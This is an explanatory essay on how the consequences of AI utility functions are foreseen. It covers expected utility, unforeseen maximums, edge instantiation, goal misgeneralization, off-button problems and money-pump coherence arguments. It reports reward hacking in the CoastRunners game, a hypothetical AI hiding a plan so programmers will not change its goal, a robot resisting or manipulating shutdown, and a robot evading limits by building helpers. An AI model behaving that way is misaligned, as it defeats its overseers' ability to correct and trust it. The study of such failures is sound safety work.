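# Evaluating the consequences of AI utility functions

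## What a utility function is and what counts as its consequences

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that an agent prefers. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe choice under uncertainty. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) also use them to set a machine's aim. A designer chooses the numbers, and the machine searches for the action with the highest expected score. A machine that always takes the highest-scoring action it can find is called a maximiser.

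A person can know the values a utility function assigns to outcomes without knowing what the AI will do. In *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard wrote that an important challenge for safe AI is understanding the consequences of AI designs, particularly of their utility functions. His 2015 book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the problem with an imaginary company, Omniscience, whose AI talks to everybody through a personal electronic companion and has learned a model of society too complex for any human to follow. The chief executive tells the AI to maximise profits. Most people given that instruction would balance it against social norms such as not stealing. The AI would consider only how theft affected profit, and would steal wherever it found a way to avoid the legal penalties.

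### Outcomes and expected utility

An outcome is something the agent has preferences about for its own sake, not merely as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

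If the three utilities are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes stay in the same order, but taking the umbrella gives 4 and leaving it gives 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Choices under uncertainty therefore depend on the gaps between the utilities as well as their order. The zero point and the unit do not matter, because adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves every choice unchanged.

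In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out when preferences can take this numerical form. Their theorem is about lotteries, meaning gambles with stated probabilities over outcomes, and it has four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes L at least as much as K, and M at least as much as L, likes M at least as much as K.
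- Continuity: if L ranks between K and M, some mixture of K and M is exactly as good as L.
- Independence: if the agent prefers M to L, it still does after someone mixes the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into both.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. That function is unique except for the choice of its zero and unit.

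Whether any actual machine meets the theorem's conditions is disputed, and the theorem does not settle the question. It also takes the probabilities as given. One commenter on the forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* thought this a serious limitation, since a real agent has to work out for itself how likely things are. A later theorem by Leonard Savage avoids this limitation by deriving both the probabilities and the utilities from the agent's preferences.

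### An agent that acts over time

The walker makes one decision, but an AI system makes a long series of them, each affecting what it can do next. To describe this, Hibbard borrowed a framework from Marcus Hutter's mathematical theory of an ideally intelligent agent.

At each time step, the agent sends an action *a* to its environment and gets back an observation *o*. The history *h* is the full list of actions and observations so far. Hibbard treats histories as the outcomes because the history is all the information an agent has about what has happened. The agent models its environment with ρ, where ρ(o | ha) is the probability of observing *o* after history *h* and action *a*. The utility function *u* gives each history a number between 0 and 1. A discount rate γ, at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks utility that comes later. Hibbard explains discounting through company profits. A dollar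 next year is worth less than a dollar today because today's dollar can earn interest, so next year's dollar counts as γ and a dollar the year after as γ².

The agent then follows three formulas, in which *ha* means the history *h* with action *a* added, and *hao* adds the observation as well:

v(h) = u(h) + γ × (the largest v(ha) over all actions a)

v(ha) = the sum, over all observations o, of ρ(o | ha) × v(hao)

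π(h) = the action a with the largest v(ha)

The first formula defines the value of a history as its own utility plus the discounted value of the best next action. The second defines the value of an action as the expected value of the histories it might lead to. Each formula uses the other, so the calculation branches into a tree of possible futures, which Hibbard compares to a chess game with the agent and the environment taking turns. The third formula gives the agent's action for every history, so π is a policy, a complete rule for what the agent does in each situation.

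Because outcomes are whole histories, a utility function can depend on what happens along the way as well as on how things end up, and it need not measure happiness or money. Hibbard points out that it can encode a set of moral rules by giving a history a lower number the more rules the agent breaks in it and the more serious those rules are.

Since no utility exceeds 1, discounting limits the total value of any future to at most 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. Without discounting, there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an agent that can press a button once for a payoff of 1 − 1/t, where t is the time step at which it presses. Waiting one more step always raises the payoff, for example from 0.9 at step 10 to about 0.91 at step 11, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. With γ = 0.9,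 the best time to press is step 4.

A reward function is narrower than a utility function. In reinforcement learning, a method that trains an agent by scoring what it does, each observation comes with a number called the reward. Hibbard's framework treats this as the special case where u(h) is the latest reward. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, has a utility function of this kind. Its environment model is a mixture of every computable world, with more weight on the simpler ones. Nobody can run AIXI, because the mixture is not computable in finite time, but theorists still use it as a benchmark. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, presents it as the upper bound on one measure of intelligence. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI from rewards to utility functions in general.

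### Why the function alone does not fix the result

Suppose an agent has two options. Option A pays a utility of 0.6 now and nothing afterwards. Option B pays nothing now and 1 one step later. By Hibbard's formulas A is worth 0.6 and B is worth γ. With γ = 0.5 the agent takes A, and with γ = 0.9 it takes B, though the utility function is identical in both cases. Other features of the agent can flip the choice as well:

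| The agent | Worth of A | Worth of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | B |
| γ = 0.9, but it believes B pays only half the time | 0.6 | 0.45 | A |
| γ = 0.9, but it ignores everything after the present step | 0.6 | 0 | A |
| γ = 0.9, and it finds an option C that pays 1 now | 0.6 | 0.9 | C |

The consequences of a utility function are the outcomes it produces together with the agent's beliefs, option set, discount rate and planning ability. The beliefs are the agent's model of its environment. The option set is all the policies the agent can find and carry out. Planning ability is how far ahead and how accurately the agent can work out what those policies are worth. Option C in the last row is harmless if the designer would also have liked it, but it is an unforeseen maximum if the designer never thought of it and would not want it.

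An agent's beliefs can change its decision even when its utility function stays the same. In one of Hibbard's examples, a robot police officer sees a hitman aiming at a victim. The best outcome, with nobody shot, has utility 1, and the worst, with both dead, has utility 0. Given the robot's estimates of what would happen, shooting the hitman has an expected utility of 0.764 and holding fire 0.36, so it shoots. If the same robot were 90 per cent sure that the hitman was bluffing and nobody would get hurt, holding fire would have an expected utility of at least 0.9, and it would wait.

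The consequences of a utility function also depend on the actual environment, whatever the agent believes about it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a well-known case from the racing game CoastRunners, where researchers trained an agent on the in-game score. The targets were placed so that the agent could score highly without finishing the course, and it learned to do so, scoring 20 per cent higher than human players on average. Nobody could have predicted this from the scoring rule alone. The same rule might have produced a decent racer on a course with the targets in other places.

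*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates why ability matters with a humanoid robot that has an essentially random goal, set by an untrained neural network that scores its camera images. A superintelligent robot would do everything it could to bring about high-scoring images, which may look nothing like the world as we know it. A robot running on an untrained policy would probably just fall over. The example is informal, but it is plausible that an agent has to be competent before a bad objective can do much damage.

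### The true objective and the proxy

Whether an outcome counts as damage depends on a standard other than the agent's own. The true objective is the designer's standard for judging outcomes, whether or not anyone can write it down. The proxy objective is the function the agent gets, which is meant to stand in for the true objective.

Marklund and his co-authors write r* for the true objective and r̂ for the proxy. They call both reward functions, but both score outcomes, so they are closer to utility functions as defined above. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected r̂, given what it knows about the environment. The designer cares about that policy's expected r*, but the agent's calculation doesn't refer to r* directly. For a coding agent, the proxy might be the number of unit tests that pass, or a model of human preferences fitted to people's choices between pairs of results.

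In a game like chess, the designer can more or less give the agent the true objective by assigning 1 to a win and 0 to a loss. Elsewhere this is harder, partly because of the effort it takes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, assume that people could in principle spell out their preferences with enough time. Until they do, they are in effect unsure which computer program would express their own preferences. Assuming that people could do this is generous, since many people's preferences may not be settled enough to spell out.

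The same paper offers a starting point for deciding when consequences are bad. Its baseline is how well things would go, by the designer's standard, if nobody deployed the agent. An agent that beats this baseline has done some good, even if it falls well short of the best possible result. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, but not by enough to count as a catastrophe.

### Three senses of "having" a utility function

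An AI's "utility function" can mean quite different things, so a claim about it may be true in one sense and false in another.

Sometimes "utility function" means a function that designers have written into the agent. Hibbard uses the term this way, and his agent uses the function, *u*, whenever it plans. If the agent works as designed, it pursues exactly what the function specifies.

People sometimes use "utility function" to mean the reward function that developers used in training. Training makes behaviour like the behaviour that earned reward more common, but the goals the agent ends up with can differ from the reward function. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and that it is usually a mistake to read it as a statement of how good each outcome is.

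In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent to move around a grid, where it gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but protected it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. When the researchers then ran the agent for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on longer episodes. This happened even though the reward function was correct, which shows that a correct reward function does not guarantee the intended goal. The problem is not an inevitable result of training on rewards, since an agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have it.

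The remaining sense is a fitted utility, a function that researchers estimate from the choices a system makes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rivals to expected utility, one can start from utilities and derive what to prefer, as a designer does, or start from preferences and derive the utilities, as someone studying a finished system does. Fitting takes the second route, and a warning that several philosophers have raised about the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and others like it applies here too. Being able to represent an agent with a utility function does not mean that the agent has one inside it. Different functions can also fit the same evidence. Someone who watched Shah's agent only in its 25-step episodes could have concluded that it always preferred shields to apples, or that it did so only while monsters were around. The two accounts predict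 different choices only once the monsters are gone.

### Three questions to keep apart

People discussing this subject tend to conflate three questions: what a given utility function would lead to, which function we should want an AI to have, and which function a particular system has now.

Researchers can ask what outcomes would follow if a given agent had a given utility function. Because this question is conditional, they can work on it before anybody builds the agent, for instance by mathematical proof or with the simulator that Hibbard proposed. They don't need a view about ethics to answer it.

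Which utility function we should want is partly a question about values. The chief executive of Omniscience faces this question on the second attempt, after telling the AI to maximise profits without harming anyone. The AI asks whether driving a hard bargain counts as harm, and adds that being generous with everyone will bankrupt the company, which will harm the shareholders. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats this as a problem of specification, which means defining how we want a system to behave. It warns that subtle errors can give unacceptable results when a system optimises rigidly for the literal specification, even in the simple case of one person with fixed and well-defined preferences. It also notes that existing approaches to alignment assume that people's preferences are fixed, stable and consistent.

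Which utility function a system has is an empirical question, and for a trained system the designers' intentions do not determine the answer. Shah and colleagues had to put their agent in a world without monsters to find out what goal it was pursuing.

Answers to the last two questions are hard to use without an answer to the first. The chief executive could not tell whether "maximise profits" was a good instruction without some idea of what the AI would do with it. A researcher who somehow read the exact utility function out of a finished system would still have to work out what would happen when that system pursued it with its particular beliefs and abilities.

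## The argument that foreseeing the consequences is a central problem

In 2012 Hibbard called understanding the consequences of AI utility functions an important challenge, but not the central one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), comes much closer to calling it central. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 talk, he argues that an AI can behave well while it is weak and then go badly wrong as it gets smarter, because it finds ways to score highly that its designers never thought of.

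The case for calling the problem central rests on four premises:

1. An advanced AI will act roughly as a maximiser.
2. It will search through options that its designers never considered.
3. A small error in its utility function can make a large difference to the outcome.
4. Designers will be unable to correct some errors afterwards.

If all four hold, designers need to know what a utility function will lead to before they run a powerful agent that pursues it. But they could instead avoid building that kind of agent or limit what it can do. So the argument shows at most that they must either foresee the consequences or find a way not to depend on foreseeing them.

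Hibbard and Yudkowsky both defend the assumption that advanced AI will maximise a utility function. In MIRI's *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an interview about his book, Hibbard argues that an agent can always choose between outcomes only if its preferences are complete and transitive, and that a utility function can express any such preferences. Yudkowsky says that someone who preferred San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose would spend a lot of money taking taxis in circles. Critics dispute how far this reasoning applies to real machines.

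### Options that the designer never considered

Designers can assess a utility function by asking how best to satisfy it. *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes how this can mislead them. A designer plans to give an AI the utility function U, but their true objective is V. The designer searches a set of policies, Π_N, and finds that π₁ has the highest expected U. They also expect π₁ to do well by V, and conclude that it would be good to build an AI that maximises U.

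But the AI searches a different set of policies, Π_M. This set contains π₁, and it also contains a policy π₀ that the designer never considered, for which

E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁]

where E[U | π] is the expected utility of following the policy π. The AI therefore prefers π₀. If π₀ is much worse than π₁ by V, or does outright harm, it is an unforeseen maximum.

Suppose the designer has thought of a thousand policies, and the best of them scores 90 on the AI's utility function. If the AI can find another policy that scores 91, it will choose that one, however bad it is by the designer's standard. Giving a maximiser more options can never lower the highest score available to it, but can make the result better or worse for the designer by any amount.

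A capable AI will almost certainly find policies that its designers haven't thought of, since this is a large part of what makes it useful. Those policies aren't necessarily bad. Chess programmers hope for unexpected winning moves, because in chess the utility function more or less matches the true objective. Unexpected policies are dangerous when the utility function differs from the true objective.

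Arbital suggests that designers miss the bad options because people look for plans that are attractive by their own standards, so plans that are both strange and terrible tend not to occur to them. The evidence is mostly anecdotal. The two most common anecdotes are about proposals by Hibbard himself and by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who did early work on self-improving AI.

### Hibbard's proposal to learn happiness from faces

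In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) suggested that simple machines should first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. Later accounts usually describe the proposal more narrowly, as giving AI the goal of making people smile. Hibbard saw some of the proposal's dangers and warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, because this might reward the machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people.

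In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used the proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a superintelligence with these values would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that the scenario contradicts itself, because the AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. This objection is a natural reaction, and *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* calls it the majority lay opinion.

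The two men argued the point by email that June, in a thread headed *Re: Two draft papers*. Yudkowsky (2006) replied that an AI cannot inspect its code and hand it back if the code does the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code." In a later message he distinguished between being able to tell two things apart and putting them in the categories a designer wants. Suppose a designer trains an AI by marking human smiles as good and dogs, cats and boats as bad. A rule that counts only human smiles fits these examples perfectly, but so does a rule that counts anything shaped like a smile. At first the AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so the designer has no chance to mark them as bad. Once it can, the second rule will let a vast number of tiny smiles outweigh any human frowns.

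Hibbard had by then dropped the hard-wiring. Hibbard (2006) pointed to a 2004 design in which the machine would keep learning to recognise happiness, with agreement from people as the reward. Yudkowsky saw the same problem with this reward, since tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might count as agreement. Later in the thread, Hibbard (2006) answered that people agree almost unanimously on what counts as a human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things as they do.

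Hibbard is probably right that a superintelligence would know what people mean by happiness, but this knowledge only helps if the AI's utility function refers to it. In the 2001 design, the function is a classifier that engineers fixed when the machines were still simple, so nothing the AI learned later about human meanings would change its aim. Yudkowsky's objection is strong against that design but weaker against a system that keeps updating its classifier, because the result then depends on details that neither he nor Hibbard specified.

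Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a different mistake. An AI that sought people's long-term life satisfaction would modify them to be easier to satisfy. He thought this made the smiley-face argument "moot". But the error he admitted is also an unforeseen maximum, and it does not require the AI to mistake anything else for a human, so it supports the claim about unforeseen options even if Hibbard was right about the smiley faces.

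### Schmidhuber's proposal to reward compression

Yudkowsky says that at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Schmidhuber proposed the "one true utility function" for AI, which was to increase the compression of data about the environment. According to Arbital, Schmidhuber called it the best and most moral utility function.

Schmidhuber's paper on the subject, *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), is more modest. It describes an agent that stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Each time the agent finds one, it gets a reward proportional to the number of bits saved. Newton's law of gravity is an example of such a discovery, because its short formula compresses many observations of falling apples. The paper adds this curiosity reward to external rewards for solving the problems people want solved, and presents art and science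 as by-products of curiosity. The New Atlantis (2009) reported on the talk as it happened and describes much the same content. The report mentions neither a moral claim nor an exchange with Yudkowsky, so the evidence for both comes from the later accounts.

According to Yudkowsky, he told Schmidhuber in the question session that the AI could score much higher by building something that encrypts a long string of 1s and later reveals the key. The encrypted string looks random and takes up a lot of space until the key appears, after which the AI can describe it in a few bits. The AI could do this repeatedly without producing any art or science.

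Schmidhuber's paper rules out two easier strategies. An agent that sits in the dark soon has nothing left to compress, and one that watches white noise never finds anything it can compress, so neither gets any further reward. The encrypted string avoids both problems because it looks like noise until the key turns it into a regular pattern.

In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks works through a version of this objection and credits it to Steve Rayhawk. The agent records 2n bits from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short seed, here n bits long, into a longer sequence that looks random. Storing the sequence takes about 2n bits until the agent finds the seed, and then only about n, because the agent can store the seed and regenerate the sequence from it. Finding the seed therefore saves about n bits, so the saving grows with n.

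The size of the reward depends on how the agent penalizes running time. If there is no penalty, the agent can store a short program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces the beginning of the sequence, so it gains nothing from finding the seed. If the penalty rises with the logarithm of the running time, finding the seed saves about log n bits, or roughly 10 when n is 1,000. But Schmidhuber's proposal is for agents with limited computing power, which can't try 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seeds, so the objection still applies to them.

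Looks suggests rewarding the agent only for compressing data that matter to people, such as books and images of faces. This rules out the example, but the designer then has to decide in advance which data matter. Schmidhuber still works on compression progress. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) study whether a self-improving system can use past progress to identify tasks or data with the potential for more. There, compression progress guides what the system works on next, a much smaller role than being the AI's only goal.

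Both anecdotes are thought experiments, and the people who retell them chose them to make a point. The anecdotes show that able researchers can overlook high-scoring options, but they don't establish how often this happens. The boat-racing agent that learned to score points without finishing the course is better evidence that a real system can find such an option.

### Why patches and modest goals may fail

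A designer who learns of a bad option can forbid it, but Arbital's *Edge instantiation* argues that another is likely to take its place because the highest-scoring solutions tend to be extreme. The entry attributes a general version of this point to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a system optimising some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values.

Suppose an AI has 1,000 kilograms of material and scores a point for every smiling face it makes. It scores 1,000 if each face weighs one kilogram and a million if each weighs one gram. The utility function doesn't include size, but smaller faces leave material for more of them, so the AI makes them as small as it can. Similarly, an AI that maximised human safety and ignored freedom would leave people with no freedom. Russell's point depends on such a trade-off, because a feature that doesn't affect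 the score could end up at any value, including its original one.

Yudkowsky's usual example is a robot that has to fill a cauldron, like the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*. If its utility rises with the amount of water, it floods the workshop. If the designer then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, the robot can stay within the limit by building other robots to do the flooding.

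A more modest goal can still lead to unwanted behavior. Suppose the utility is 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 if it doesn't, so extra water adds no utility. The robot still can't be certain that the cauldron is full, because it might malfunction or something might remove some of the water. If pouring four buckets and stopping gives a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the expected utility is 0.999. If building helpers that repeatedly refill the cauldron raises the chance to 99.99 per cent, the expected utility is 0.9999, so the robot builds them for a gain of 0.0009. A penalty of 0.001 for building helpers would reverse that choice, but the designer would have to foresee the helpers and then whatever the robot would do instead.

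Another approach is satisficing, where the agent accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. If the threshold is an expected utility of 0.999, flooding the workshop also meets it, so what the agent does depends on how it comes up with plans. Arbital gives the example of a planning routine that tries to use as little disk space as possible and happens to suggest the flood. The agent might also build a second agent that is a full maximiser, since this could be a simple way to reach the threshold. A satisficer might well stop after four buckets, but the threshold alone does not guarantee that it will.

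Yudkowsky also considers subtracting a penalty for every change the robot makes to the world. This would cover side effects that nobody had listed, but "change" is hard to define. If the penalty depends on how many things an action affects, it stops working once the robot learns about gravity, because moving any object slightly affects everything else, so every action gets the same penalty. If the robot instead compares the world with how it would have been had the robot done nothing, it has a reason to cancel out its good effects as well. For example, after curing someone's cancer, it would want the patient to die anyway so that the death statistics stayed the same.

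Other remedies shrink the set of options that could contain a bad maximum. Designers could limit an AI to narrow tasks, to plans close to ones people have approved, or to imitating what a person would do. According to Arbital, each of these should help, but none is likely to be enough alone. The argument also assumes that human values are too complex to write down in full. If they were simple, designers could specify them exactly, and the highest-scoring option would be the one they wanted. The harm caused by an error of a given size depends on the setting, and determining it is partly a mathematical question.

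### Whether designers can fix errors as they appear

Engineers rarely foresee every fault. They build something, see where it fails and improve it, and AI developers could do the same. This works for errors that show up early and do limited damage. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, describe how autonomous trading programs lost the firm Knight Capital $440 million on 1 August 2012. The firm had to raise $400 million quickly to avoid bankruptcy, but others could learn from the mistake.

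Yudkowsky replies that tests on a weak AI provide little evidence about how a strong one will behave. He compares them to drawing balls from a barrel. After enough draws, you can estimate the mix of black and white balls, but the estimate is no use for another barrel. An AI that becomes smarter can find and carry out policies that were beyond it during testing, and its good test results don't cover those policies. The formal definition of an unforeseen maximum also fits this situation if Π_N stands for the AI's options during development and Π_M for its options after it becomes more capable.

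In his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky applies this to the smiling faces. At first the AI makes people smile in ordinary ways, and experiments seem to confirm that the method works. The 2016 talk adds a series of patches. The AI suggests injecting people with heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. Once it is smarter, it finds that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates, which the penalty does not cover. By then it can predict that the programmers would change its utility function if they knew, so it does not tell them about the plan. Yudkowsky calls this a fable and says he does not mean it as the most likely outcome.

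If AI improves in small steps, however, each step brings a few new options, and people may notice the bad ones while they are still easy to fix. In one small example, longer training episodes were enough to avoid the flaw in the shield-collecting agent that Shah and colleagues trained. New circumstances can therefore expose an error without making it permanent. The error becomes permanent if the AI does irreversible harm before anybody reacts, or if it can stop people from correcting it.

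A maximiser can have reasons to interfere with its off button, the obvious safeguard. Suppose that the cauldron robot gets a utility of 1 for a full cauldron if nobody has pressed the button, and 1 for shutting down safely if someone has. It will try to get someone to press the button if it expects to score more that way, and try to stop them if it expects to score less. Researchers have tried adding a constant to make the two cases equal in value. According to Yudkowsky, the robot then acts as if nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to keep the button connected. In 2016 he described the problem as unsolved.

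He compares building such an AI to launching a space probe. Engineers can design a probe to accept software updates, but they lose it if a fault cuts off the updates. He accepts that the comparison depends on how capable AI becomes. People who think AI will never be smarter than humans have no reason to worry about an AI that is too smart to switch off, and slow progress would give everyone more warning. Some errors would plausibly be beyond repair in an AI that could hide its plans and resist its operators. Most errors may still be repairable, and testing remains a good way to find those.

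### Airbags before cars

Even if designers need to foresee the consequences eventually, they might not be able to do useful work on the problem yet. In MIRI's interview, Luke Muehlhauser asked Hibbard about an objection from the computer scientist Michael Littman. Littman wrote that proposing ways to combat the threat from general AI was like trying to "engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". He argued that safety depends on context, and that the context was "still absurdly speculative".

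Hibbard replied that people were already working hard on AI and knew enough about it to anticipate some of the dangers. The first car designers knew that cars would carry people at speed, which could injure them, as accidents with horse carriages had shown. They also knew that cars would need a concentrated source of energy, which could catch fire or explode. AI designers could likewise foresee that an AI that serves people well will have to know a lot about them, and that nobody will be able to check everything it does. Hibbard also thought the stakes were higher with AI, because no single car carries the whole of humanity and there is time to notice the slower harms of cars, such as pollution.

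Muehlhauser and Hibbard call this kind of work exploratory engineering, a term Eric Drexler used for studying what known physical laws allow, whether or not anybody has the tools to build it. They extend the term to mathematical models of AI agents. A proof about all agents of a certain type covers agents that nobody has built, whereas testing and formal verification require a particular system. They cite as precedents Alan Turing, who described what computers could and could not do several years before anybody built one, and the scientists who worked out the principles of spaceflight before Sputnik. In 1973 Butler Lampson used theoretical models to identify the confinement problem, a computer security problem that other researchers then worked on.

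Foresight of this kind concerns an agent's general tendencies rather than its particular actions. Yudkowsky points out that to predict exactly where a top chess program will move, you would have to play as well as it does. But you can be confident that it will beat a human. Similarly, designers may not know what a superintelligent maximiser will do but still expect the result to score highly on its utility function. Proofs about what high-scoring results have in common could therefore be useful even if nobody can predict the AI's plans.

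The historical examples are all successes, so we can't use them to estimate how often exploratory work fails. Muehlhauser and Hibbard concede that their models, based on Hutter's AIXI, might not lead to useful designs, and that some experts doubt whether approximating AIXI will lead to human-level AI. Littman's objection is weaker now that engineers have capable AI systems to examine. But theory about one kind of agent may still not apply to the kind that companies build.

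### Whether political dangers are greater

Since his first paper on future AI in 2001, Hibbard has thought that the largest risks are "political rather than technical". In his 2012 paper, he writes that the greatest danger comes from military and economic competition. AI that surpasses humans is likely to be a tool in that competition, he writes, so its motives will be hostile to some people.

He gives two other examples in the interview. The owners of an AI like the one at Omniscience could use it to manipulate society. Wealthy people could also buy greater intelligence and use it to become wealthier still. He expects regulation to be difficult, because large numbers of lawyers will use AI to make the rules more complicated. He notes that the American banking act of 1933 was 37 pages long and the 2010 act was 848.

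An economist who replied to Yudkowsky on Econlib (2016) is more dismissive of accidents. The economist calls AI being "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since no person or group is automatically nice either. The economist finds it plausible that some AI will be dangerous, but only because many governments will deliberately make it so, and considers this no more frightening than the dangerous governments that already exist. The economist adds that a greater role for AI might even be slightly reassuring, given how much human error and passion have mattered in nuclear politics.

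If a government deliberately builds an AI to harm its enemies, knowing the consequences of the utility function won't prevent the harm, and might even help the government target them more effectively. This is a good reason not to rank foresight above every other problem. But a government or company that gives an AI a ruthless goal may also get results it did not want. Hibbard hoped his proposed simulator would help by alerting people who build powerful AI to the long-term effects of decisions they make in the heat of competition.

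## Whether advanced AI will act on a utility function

Hibbard's agents maximise a function that their designers wrote, but today's language models get their behaviour from training. Anyone who expects systems like these to end up as maximisers needs a reason, and the usual one is the coherence argument. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces it to Steve Omohundro and Yudkowsky. It has three steps:

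1. If an agent's preferences break any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, someone can offer it a series of trades that it will accept and that is certain to leave it worse off.
2. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, and accepting such trades is incompetent, so advanced AI will not accept them.
3. Advanced AI will therefore meet all four conditions, and by the theorem it will act as if it maximises expected utility.

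The conclusion is only about behaviour, not about what goes on inside the AI.

### A money pump

Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of an academic in 1955 choosing between three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because the better title is worth more to them than an extra $500. But they prefer C to A, because an extra $1,000 is worth more to them than the better title.

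The academic starts with contract A. The dean offers three swaps in turn, each for $20: A for C, C for B, and B for A. The academic accepts each one and ends up with contract A again, $60 poorer. The dean can then repeat the offers.

An academic who knew about all three offers in advance would avoid this. They would see that moving from C to B leads to A, which they like less than C, so they would pay $20 for C and stop there.

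Gustafsson answers by changing the order of the offers. The dean now begins by asking for $20 to let the academic keep A for good. If they refuse, he will offer B, and if they refuse B, he will offer C. The academic reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take C over A. Refusing B would therefore leave them with C, and since they prefer B to C, they would accept B. So if they refuse to pay now, they will end up with B, and they prefer A to B by enough to pay the $20. They pay, although they could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer. With more rounds, the loss can pass $1 million, as long as the academic's preferences stay the same when the sums of money change.

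This is a strong argument against cyclic preferences, and Gustafsson gives similar ones for completeness and independence. For continuity he finds only something close to a money pump. An agent that breaks this condition might pay a penny to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, however small. That looks odd, but it isn't a certain loss, because the agent gets a lower risk in return.

### Whether AI would avoid exploitation

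Bales points to the gap over continuity, which is fairly easy to repair, for instance by assuming continuity to keep the model simple. The objections to the second step are more serious. Bales notes that organisations under heavy competitive pressure can have cyclic preferences and still do well. Suppose a company board has three members who rank three plans from best to worst. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many boards still use majority voting, presumably because hardly anybody manages to exploit them or because it has other advantages.

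An exploiter running a money pump has to know the agent's preferences and control the goods the agent wants. Most people who take advantage of others use easier methods, such as lying or using better knowledge of the stock market. Even perfectly consistent preferences don't protect an agent against these methods.

Consistency also has drawbacks. Developers could instead spend the same effort on making the AI better at finance, which might protect it more. Maximising expected utility exactly would require an intractable amount of computation for an agent with a detailed model of the world. And an AI with cyclic preferences that helps to train its successor may not want to remove the cycles. If it prefers C to A, but the successor's acyclic preferences rank A above C, the successor will pay to swap C for A, which the first AI thinks is a change for the worse.

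Bales concludes that concerns about exploitation will probably push AI some way towards behaving like a maximiser, especially in situations it meets often or where somebody is likely to exploit it. This weaker claim is more plausible than the original, and it changes the question to how closely AI will resemble a maximiser. The post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* suggests that the pressure towards consistency grows with capability. The first AI to match humans might then be only about as consistent as people are, which could give researchers years to work with it before anything closer to a true maximiser arrived. But more intelligence may not bring more consistency. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer than humans to meeting the conditions, perhaps because an agent that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent.

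### Whether any behaviour maximises something

Even if the argument succeeded, its conclusion might be empty. Bales describes an agent that swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. Its preferences look cyclic, but it may instead value a banana more than an apple at time 1, a carrot more than a banana at time 2, and an apple more than a carrot at time 3. On this account, every trade gave the agent what it wanted and was worth the penny.

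Any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility in the same way, by assigning positive utility to the actions the agent takes and zero to all others. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) makes the same point about utility functions over whole histories, the kind Hibbard uses. So the statement that an AI will act as if it maximises some utility function does not rule out any behaviour.

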